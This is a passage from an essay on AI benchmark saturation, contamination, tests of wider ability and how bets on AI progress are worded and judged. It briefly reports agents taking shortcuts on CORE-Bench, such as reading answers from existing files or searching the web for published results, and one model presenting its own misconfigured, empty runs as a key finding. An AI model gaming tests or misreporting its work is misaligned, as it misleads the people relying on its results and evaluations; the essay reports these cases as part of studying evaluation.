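| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
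| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

Three of the five benchmarks are highly saturated at the default setting. At α = 1, only LiveBench is highly saturated, and only barely. The order of the five stays the same, so the index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for judging whether any one is saturated. The default is also very demanding. Akhtar and colleagues count two scores as different, at 95% confidence, only if R is at least 1.96. Humanity's Last Exam has an R of 1.23, so its first and fifth models would count as indistinguishable despite a gap of more than 11 points.

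The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. It measures only the gap, and the study treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench has the highest index of the five, at 0.99, but the best models scored only about 79% on it, and Akhtar and colleagues describe that result as stagnation. A high index therefore can't be interpreted as evidence about a plateau without the scores.

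### What predicts saturation

To choose their benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 technical reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks in them. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had good public results, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. This gave them 60 benchmarks, and a team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each.

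The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, tests six hypotheses. They are that a benchmark saturates faster if its questions are public, if it is only in English, if software wrote some or all of the questions, if the answers are multiple-choice or similar, if it is old and popular, or if the questions follow a template. The February version lists only the first five, although it also reports a result for templates.

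Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with at least 0.9. These counts use α = 0.5, and a higher α would reduce them. They also include stagnated benchmarks, so they do not mean that AI has mastered half of the tests in common use.

Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. In the February version, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were highly saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. This difference is modest, and the trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests do separate models better, but a study using this index would find some effect of size even if they didn't, because the formula depends on the number of questions. If the test in the worked example had 400 questions instead of 10,000, the same scores of 92% and 90% would give an index of 0.95 instead of 0.78.

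Keeping questions private gave benchmarks no clear protection against saturation, but the evidence is thin. The February version counts only 8 private benchmarks against 52 public ones, and the ICML version counts 4 against 56. With only four, one more saturated benchmark would raise the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that relies on private questions or answers from 40% in September to 60% in October, to stop developers from gaming the tests. This is reasonable because privacy guards against leaks, but it is also reasonable to expect that a model that gets better at the skill being tested will eventually saturate a private benchmark too.

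Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among the expert benchmarks at similar ages, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, were still unsaturated after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were much older on average, and with only 60 benchmarks it is hard to separate the effect of authorship from that of age. A large, expert-written benchmark is probably the better choice for a long bet, though the study doesn't estimate how many years longer it would last.

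### From 8% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because older tests had become too easy. The best models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* calls HLE "the last academic exam of its kind for AI".

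| Date | Top score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | All questions, at launch |
| April 2025 | 18.6% | Questions without images |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | With tools |

The first figure comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) and the second from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). Anthropic reported the third when it released Claude Fable 5.2. The conditions differ, and part of the rise may come from the tools, which let a model do more than answer from memory. Even so, within 22 months the best model was getting about three-quarters right on a test that leading models had almost completely failed.

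*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on HLE, came out in *Nature* a year after the test's launch. Nine months later, Artificial Analysis replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version from the same makers. Claude Opus 5.5 led on the new test with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. These scores can't be compared with the 74.2%, because the questions are different and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HLE-Diamond as a test without tools. A chart that combined them would show a drop from November's 74.2% to the next HLE-Diamond result, if that result were close to October's.

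Artificial Analysis replaced HLE before it was saturated. In November, the best model still missed a quarter of the questions, even with tools. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a benchmark will stay in the main comparisons until its scores reach the ceiling.

### When the benchmark in a prediction changes

Suppose someone predicted in January 2025 that no model would score 80% on Humanity's Last Exam before 2028. The name soon referred to several versions of the test. Phan and colleagues launched it with 3,000 questions, the preview leaderboard has 2,700, and a later version has 2,500. Scale Labs explains that the test's makers removed some questions and replaced some of those with others from a reserve pool. A successor with a similar name, HLE-Diamond, followed. If the best model scored 82% on one version and 76% on another, the forecaster and their critics could each claim to be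 right.

The two sides could keep using the original questions, since anyone can still run a new model on them. But testers tend to stop using old benchmarks. If the criteria require a published score above 80%, the prediction of a plateau could come true just because testing stopped. To avoid that, the two sides have to agree in advance on who will run the old test at the end and who will pay for it.

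They could instead move to the successor, but then 80% would no longer mean the same thing. For example, CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them in its index, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solves all 30 easier questions, its score on the full set is 84%. A prediction that no model would reach 80% would then be false on the full set but still open on the harder one.

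In this case the two sides can convert the threshold exactly. A score of 80% on the full set means 56 correct answers. A model that solves the 30 easier questions needs 26 of the other 40, so the equivalent threshold on those 40 is 65%. This works only if the new test is a known part of the old one. Otherwise the two sides have to use the scores of models that took both tests to work out which new score matches the old threshold, which is guesswork if no model has yet come close to that threshold.

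Changes to a test can help either the sceptic or the optimist. Harder questions favour the sceptic by lowering scores, while corrections to the answer key can favour the optimist. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 94%, so a prediction that no model will reach 95% is almost safe. Correcting the key makes that prediction much riskier. Changes can also have little effect on scores. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, added new ones and corrected others, and models' overall results fell by only 2 points on average.

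An index that combines many benchmarks can change even more at once. On 2 September 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 59 on its Intelligence Index. On 27 October it introduced version 5 of the index, with harder tests, and the best model scored 58. The gap between that model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points on the previous version to 12. A prediction that open-weight models would fall at least 10 points behind could have come true that day because the tests changed. The criteria need to name a version of the index, as with METR's time horizons.

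Test makers can also leave more room for improvement without writing new questions, by scoring more strictly. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four similar ones and gave credit only when a model got all four right. The best five models scored 96–98% on individual questions but 80.5–92.4% on families. Much of the wider spread is arithmetic, since a model that is right 96% of the time gets four independent questions right only 85% of the time. The stricter rule still measures something users care about. But a bet on the test would have to specify the scoring rule, because the same model can score 98% under one rule and 92% under the other.

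## Telling wider ability from higher scores

Saturated benchmarks can hide progress, but rising scores can also exaggerate it, because developers can raise a model's score without making it better at anything else. Someone who predicts a plateau in general ability can therefore accept every published score and still say that AI has stalled. Settling that disagreement requires other kinds of tests.

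### Four ways to beat a benchmark

- Wider ability: the model has improved at the skill itself, so it also does better on tasks unlike those it trained on. Researchers call this generalisation.
- Practice: the developer trained the model on many tasks of the same kind as the benchmark's. The improvement is real but may not extend much further.
- Leaked answers: the training data contained the questions or close copies of them, so the model can repeat answers instead of working them out. This is known as contamination.
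- Shortcuts: the model gets the right answer without doing the work that the test is supposed to measure, for instance by reading it from a file that the test's makers forgot to remove.

A student who does well in a French exam may speak good French, or may have drilled past papers, seen the questions beforehand or copied from a poster on the classroom wall.

Developers are allowed to train a model on the kinds of questions a test uses, but this practice can make new models look like a bigger advance than they are. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared open-weight models from before and after November 2023 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and on school mathematics problems. The newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave every model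 the same extra training on each kind of question, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Outsiders can rarely do this with frontier models, whose weights are mostly private, so they have to change the test instead.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a model that has done well on a benchmark.

| Explanation | New questions of the same kind | Altered questions | Tasks from another field | Real work |
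|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider ability | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds or falls a little | Improves |
| Practice | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls | Improves only on similar tasks |
| Leaked answers | Score falls | Score falls, most of all where the right answer has changed | Score falls | Hardly changes |
| Shortcuts | Score holds if the new questions have the same flaw | Depends on whether the flaw remains | Score falls unless those tasks share the flaw | Hardly changes |

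These predictions assume that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange. A score can also have several causes at once.

### Fresh and private questions

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews how Google DeepMind's systems did. In 2024, two of them earned 28 of the 42 points, but experts first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took days of computing. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants.

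Leaked answers can't explain that rise, but training on past Olympiad problems can, because decades of them are available. The test is also so small that one problem is worth a sixth of the marks.

Private tasks also protect against leaks. For its *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code that companies had never put on the public internet and set ten tasks like those their engineers do, such as correcting bills or moving customers to a new system. It tested eight combinations of model and coding tool, running each combination eight times per task. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8% (31 of its 80 runs).

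The private coding tasks may be harder than the public ones, so leaks may not explain why scores are higher on the public tests. A fair comparison would need public and private tasks that take engineers equally long. The 80 runs also cover only ten tasks, so replacing one task that a model always solves with one it never solves would lower its score by ten points.

### Altered questions

Testers can also keep a question and change its details. For *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), Gulati, Miranda and colleagues collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, and wrote a program that changed the variables and constants in 100 of them. A student who understands a problem should do about as well on the altered version. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model they tested, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered ones. The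 other 18 models also scored lower on the altered problems.

A fall of that size suggests that the models had remembered some of the answers, or at least some of the working. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, since o1-preview dates from 2024. If a model's score did not fall, that would rule out only memorization, because practice on Putnam problems would help with both versions.

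Another approach is to remove the information needed to solve the problem and see whether the model still succeeds. SWE-bench is a test in which models fix real bugs in public software projects. In a 2025 study cited by Margondai and colleagues, Liang and colleagues showed models only the bug report, without any code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% for projects in SWE-bench and 53% for other projects.

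Since 53% is already high, bug reports must often contain enough information to identify the file. The extra 23 points suggest that the models relied on memory, but they don't show that the models had memorised the fixes. SWE-bench uses popular projects, and a model may have learned how they are organised, as an experienced programmer would.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to make practice less useful. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so practice should help less than it does for most exams.

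The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. According to Margondai and colleagues, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts and typically took 2.2 minutes, while the best models scored under 5% at release. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. *GPT-6 Astra*, by OpenAI, reports that a model the company launched in September 2026 scored 99.9% on it.

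This is strong evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have seen, but the size of the jump is less certain. MindStudio, a software company, points out that OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps of a game, and compared it with older models tested without it. The ARC Prize team, which runs the tests, called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it did not prove general intelligence.

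Astra's other results support that caution. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch AI's index by subject. Astra had the highest overall score at the time, 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such uneven abilities "jagged" and argue for measuring the unevenness directly. For a plateau bet, this means that a record in one subject doesn't show equal progress in the others.

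### CORE-Bench after saturation

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent (a model that can run programs and use other tools over many steps) can rerun a published research paper's code and reproduce its results. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), an agent using the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 44% on the easiest level, which supplies the code's output, and 16% on the hardest, CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to install the software and work out which commands to run. By 2026 the best agents scored close to the maximum on CORE-Bench Hard.

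In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) investigated what those high scores meant by searching the agents' logs with a language model and reading many of the logs themselves. In the 45 tasks they found 15 errors, including wrong answers in the key and tasks that nobody could solve, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. Typically, the agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the code. Many of these flaws had gone unnoticed because weaker agents did not get far enough to run into them.

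If shortcuts had produced the high scores, removing them should have lowered the scores. Nadgir and colleagues built a set of 39 tasks with the shortcuts removed and the answer key corrected. The best agent still got every task right, and the next four missed only one each. Shortcuts were therefore not the main reason for the saturation, although correcting the answer key raises scores, which could have hidden part of the drop from removing the shortcuts.

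The researchers then tried other fields. The original tasks came from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The new set had ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, which differed in their model and settings, took both tests. They averaged 94.0% on the corrected set and 90.8% on the new one. Four did better on the new tasks and eight did worse. Each of the 19 new tasks is worth 5.3 points, so the average fall of 3.2 points was less than the value of one task.

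That makes a narrow skill limited to a few fields unlikely, but three things weaken the result:

- The field changed and the job didn't. Practice at rerunning research code would help in physics as much as in medicine.
- The new tasks date from the same time as CORE-Bench Hard, so newer models may have met the papers and their code in training.
- In the last round of corrections, the researchers looked for errors only in tasks that agents had failed. They removed five tasks and regraded one, which would tend to raise the scores.

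Even a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of 83%, at 95% confidence.

The software around the model mattered far more than the field. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent. In one failed run, it tried a shortcut by searching the web for the paper's published result, but submitted a figure from the wrong experiment. Yet CORE-Agent also produced the highest score, 100%, with Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who tests for wider ability with a single agent could therefore mistake a poor match between model and software for a limit of the model.

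Models can still improve on a saturated test in ways other than accuracy, such as cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and a high-effort version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run.

### Work that its users judge

Nadgir and colleagues also tried the skill on real papers. Five of the researchers each attempted to reproduce results from ten papers, five with an agent's help and five without. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger, since five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit. The agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. The experiment can't show how often the results were right, because nobody had independently checked the correct answers.

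Epoch AI tested models on a much wider range of work. Its staff chose tasks they regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to human colleagues. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

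A score of 65% on a task is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work if a person had submitted it. In an experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's charts. This was a month after Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

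The November round tested newer models and had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Their index scores were roughly level and would not have revealed this 17-point gap.

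Together, the two rounds are evidence against a plateau. If the tasks and grading were comparable, the best average rose from 65% to 82% in about three weeks. All of that rise came from Anthropic's model, while OpenAI's new model scored the same as its old one.

Epoch AI's test is not enough on its own, because it covers one small organisation and its graders have to judge things like whether a chart is clear. Epoch AI also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That would matter a great deal in a bet, because if the staff keep removing the tasks that models master, the average could stay below 100% for ever, however much of their work AI takes over.

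The choice of tasks also has a large effect on how capable models seem. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of high-value work in fields such as law, chip design and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. Margondai and colleagues report that on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, professionals in a blind comparison rated the best model of 2025 at least as good as human experts in just under half of cases. Neither result shows whether AI is still improving. Measuring that requires giving the same tasks to successive models.

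### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, the writer who argued in November that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what models can do, compared two estimates of the 80% time horizon. For the first, he converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons, much as Ho and colleagues had done. The second came from data on successive models doing real research work inside OpenAI and Google.

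The benchmark estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam put this at 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he used benchmark estimates for the models that the companies had used, the ratios were 33 and 41. If the internal figures were the same in both comparisons, those estimates were between six and seven hours.

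The ratios of 33 and 41 are more reliable than the larger ones because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But each is meaningful only if both sides of the ratio measure the same thing.

Naam took Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a short public description of the model that Google DeepMind updated on 13 October. For OpenAI, he used the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI had described how it measures success. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI still used that method in November.

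| | METR's tasks | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | METR chose a fixed set | Researchers gave agents whatever they wanted done |
| Length of task | People's actual times where METR has them, estimates elsewhere | Estimates of how long a person would need |
| Success | A fixed scoring rule | An AI system classified each session |
| Unclear outcomes | The scoring rule decides | OpenAI left them out |

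METR's and OpenAI's estimates may differ most in task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes a small experiment in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. METR's task times come mostly from people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, a task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might count as one or two on OpenAI's.

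Some requests in real work are also impossible, perhaps because the data don't exist or the researcher has misunderstood the problem. Naam discusses this objection. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed in 94% of the possible ones to succeed in 80% of all cases. On METR's curve with a β of 1, that cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. Combined with the difference in human times, this would produce a ratio of between 20 and 72 even if the model were equally good at both kinds of work.

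Other differences work in Naam's favour. Researchers presumably give agents tasks they expect them to manage, and leaving out unclear outcomes may remove some unnoticed failures. The ratio is therefore a poor estimate of how much benchmarks exaggerate, but Naam's basic observation still holds. OpenAI found that, in the six months before its September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A time horizon of several hours seems to imply that an agent can complete such tasks without being corrected along the way.

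In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argued against the forecast that AI will soon improve itself explosively, but he did not predict a plateau. He expected very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology, and noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Does messy work improve later?

Naam's critics could accept that models do much worse on messy work than on tidy tests and still deny that this shows a limit. In their view, models improve at messy work too, but reach any given level later. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that results were still much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. This fits both views, which differ about future progress.

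OpenAI's own figures are the best available test. The first two rows of the table show the success rates of agents working without help, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
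| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says, and is close to the 12 minutes that his ratios imply. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a pace of one doubling every five months, which is faster than the seven months METR found for its benchmark tasks from 2019 to early 2025. Someone who bet on a plateau in March could therefore have won if the bet used the 80% horizon but lost if it used the 50% horizon.

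Neither result is secure. The 80% horizons are far below two hours, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The Rundown AI also notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. With equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would have been 52%. Changing the mix to 70% checks and 30% coding tasks would have raised it to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

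Other evidence favours the critics. METR rated its tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether a mistake is hard to undo. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set. However, the messiest task had only 8 of the 16 signs, and METR thought writing a good research paper would have at least 9. Margondai and colleagues report that performance on GDPval roughly tripled between OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models. OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, but outside professionals compared the work.

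A delay is also likely because steady gains on single steps can take a while to show up as finished tasks. As a small example, a model can now finish the chart-making task that Epoch AI dropped. The evidence from 2026 supports a large gap between benchmarks and real work better than it supports a plateau in wider ability hidden by rising benchmark scores. That evidence would be stronger if Epoch AI or OpenAI had used the same tasks throughout.

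### What would show a hidden plateau

Before the period starts, both sides would need to set aside a collection of real tasks from several fields, keep it private and agree on who will grade the work. Each new frontier model would attempt the same tasks with the software that suits it best. A plateau in general ability beneath rising scores would then produce all of the following results:

- Scores on public benchmarks keep rising clearly.
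- The gains shrink or vanish on altered questions, or on tasks from fields in which developers have given their models little practice.
- The best success rate on the private tasks stays within its margin of error, at both the 50% and the 80% level if the bet uses time horizons.
- People who use the models save no more time than they did with earlier ones, and pay no less for the same work.

A low success rate isn't enough to establish a plateau, because the rate could still be rising. One company's disappointing results aren't enough either. In Epoch AI's test, OpenAI's score stayed at 65% while Anthropic's rose by 17 points.

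A clear rise in scores on the private tasks in several unrelated fields would refute the prediction of a plateau, even if every model still fell short of a human professional. A rise in only one field would not be enough, because training on similar tasks could explain it. If success rose at the 50% level but not at the 80% level, models would have become more capable without becoming more dependable, and the bettors should agree in advance which of these counts.

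The collection also has to be large. If graders used a new set of 100 tasks for each test, the margin of error would be about 14 points at 95% confidence, so an increase from 40% to 50% would fall within it. With 400 tasks the margin would be about 7 points, and the same increase would count. Giving every model the same tasks narrows the margin further, but with only ten or twenty tasks, graders would still miss all but the largest changes.

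## How bets on AI progress are worded and judged

Setting aside hundreds of private tasks is a lot of work for a bet between two people, so most bettors use a simpler criterion: a score on a published test, a list of tasks, a rate of improvement or somebody's opinion. Each kind tends to fail in a different way.

### Seven thresholds

In early 2022 a member of the forum LessWrong wrote that there was a better than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Two researchers thought this greatly overstated. That April, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, bet that no more than one of these seven events would happen by 1 January 2026:

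- A model scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.
- A company trains a model with more than 10^30 calculations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- A model scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt.
- A model wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
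- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for that date, or 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. One person took the even-odds bet at $500 a side, and another took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500.

The detailed terms were carefully written. The robot's error rate had to be below 1%, and if the two sides disagreed about a demonstration, they would email the person responsible for it. Test scores had to appear in a public document, and models trained on the test questions did not count.

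Matthew Barnett nevertheless conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Tamay Besiroglu followed that December. The wording was clear enough, but Barnett wrote in a retrospective that almost every threshold was much easier to reach than he had assumed. He had believed people who called MATH difficult, but when he later downloaded the problems, he estimated that about 80% were routine. The best score at the time, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, already an old and weak model. In APPS, a program could pass all the checks without being correct. The training-cost threshold would be met if computing power merely kept growing at its usual pace. The robot was the only threshold he still considered a sound choice.

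The number of events also made the sceptics less likely to win. If each of the seven had a 30% chance of happening and none affected the others, the chance of two or more happening would be 67%.

Sceptics can also win a bet on a threshold without any slowdown in AI. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett, who had bet on the sceptics' side, wrote that he expected to lose unless something strange happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on the chosen benchmarks.

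### Ten tasks and a panel of judges

On 30 December 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks the bet covers. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

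A panel of judges will decide the bet, which may take months, and both bettors must approve the panel. A task counts if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried. The systems may be adapted to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not be enough.

The judges have no reason to rule before the end of 2027, so the middle column of the table is an estimate based on the evidence up to December 2026 and the generous budget.

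| Task | State in December 2026 | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | Open | "Know when to laugh" |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Probably met | "Reliably" |
| Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times* | Open | "Engaging", "obvious hallucinations" |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Open. GPT-6 Astra mastered the small games of ARC-AGI-3, which are much simpler than most video games | "Almost any" |
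| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met, since the budget allows a check of every citation | "Cogent, persuasive" |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Open | "Reliably", "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not met | "Calibre" |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not met | "Calibre" |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Open | "Paradigm-shifting", "little or no human involvement" |
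| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably met | How much background reading a proof may need |

On this estimate, three tasks are probably met, five are open and two are not met. Brundage needs eight to win, so all five open tasks would have to be met. At least one of the three prize-calibre tasks must be among the eight, because there are only seven others.

The discovery task is his best chance of the three. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP could count, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and a judge could accept that a proof was extremely difficult but not that it shifted a paradigm. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous, but Levent Alpöge guided Claude to it, so a judge would have to decide whether that guidance was "little" human involvement.

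For the coding task, the answer depends on what success rate counts as "reliably." In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer considers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The writer expects that at the end of 2026, models will complete such tasks 50% of the time when they would take a person years or even decades, and 90% of the time when they would take hours or days. Showing that 10,000 lines contain no bugs is also much harder than showing that they pass a set of tests.

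The two men clarified the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to translate the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. A system with a 95% chance of getting each paper right would pass only 36% of the time (0.95^20). The papers may use only theorems already in computer-checked libraries, or theorems that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading no more than N extra pages, where the bettors left N "TBA".

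A task list covers more of what people mean by intelligence than a single benchmark does, but most of its tasks need someone to judge the result. Forecasts about the list differ widely. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 85% chance that AI would complete the legal task by the end of 2027. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast that no single system would complete more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

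### A change of pace

In Jacob Pfau's Manifold market, *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)*, traders bet on whether it would take AI less than a year to go from succeeding at more than half of tasks that take a person 15–60 minutes to doing the same with tasks of one to four hours. The second group of tasks is four times as long as the first, so a Yes would require the length of tasks AI can do to double in under six months on average. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the increase would take 14 months and the answer would be No.

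Judging the bet as worded required somebody to keep reporting success rates for groups of tasks. METR had switched to reporting time horizons, so in September 2025 Pfau had to choose a substitute already knowing the results. He replaced each range with its geometric mean, which is 30 minutes for the first and two hours for the second.

This was a reasonable conversion, because on METR's curve with β = 1, a model with a 30-minute horizon succeeds at 67% of 15-minute tasks and 33% of hour-long ones, which averages 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a horizon of 29 minutes in October 2024, and GPT-5 passed two hours ten months later, in August 2025. The 29 minutes was just short of Pfau's 30-minute mark, but a later starting date would only have shortened the time between the two milestones. Pfau invited objections and resolved the market to Yes the next day.

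The measurement method has to stay usable from the first date to the second, and both dates depend on when companies release their models. If no model had passed two hours until November 2025, the answer would have been No. The wording of Pfau's question also made Yes more likely, because he would accept a fast enough jump in either coding tasks or AI assistant tasks.

### What one person thinks

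Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lists dozens of predictions. In June 2026, traders gave a 96% chance to "The METR time horizon will exceed 20 hours" and 93% to "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025". The "I" is the user who created the market. Computer use means operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

The first prediction looks much more objective because it refers to a published number at a stated success rate. But METR's measurements are unreliable at that length, so a published figure of 21 hours would make the prediction come true even if the model's real horizon were below 20. The second prediction avoids this problem, but traders have to guess what one stranger will think at the end of the year, since the creator promises only to use "my best judgement".

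Judges also make mistakes about plain facts. The same list included a prediction that GPT-4o would remain free to use. The creator thought it was still free because they could open the model, but they had a paid subscription without realising it. They resolved the prediction to No, although one trader thought it should be cancelled because the model had not been free when the year began.

Grading a prediction with undefined terms depends on opinion, even if nobody intended it to. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* and grades his own forecasts. According to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), Benaich graded his previous ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. He counts a prediction with several conditions as a hit only if all of them are met. But the last prediction in his new list is "AGI 2027", which he doesn't define, so next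 year's grade will depend on what he then takes AGI to mean.

Opinion can be useful for judging claims about how an advance feels. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from June 2026, grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts. Models had reached the benchmark scores, but the grader gave him no credit for a "shocking qualitative leap" because the leap had not felt as dramatic as he had described. A market on whether informed people think AI has "hit a wall" needs the same kind of judgement.

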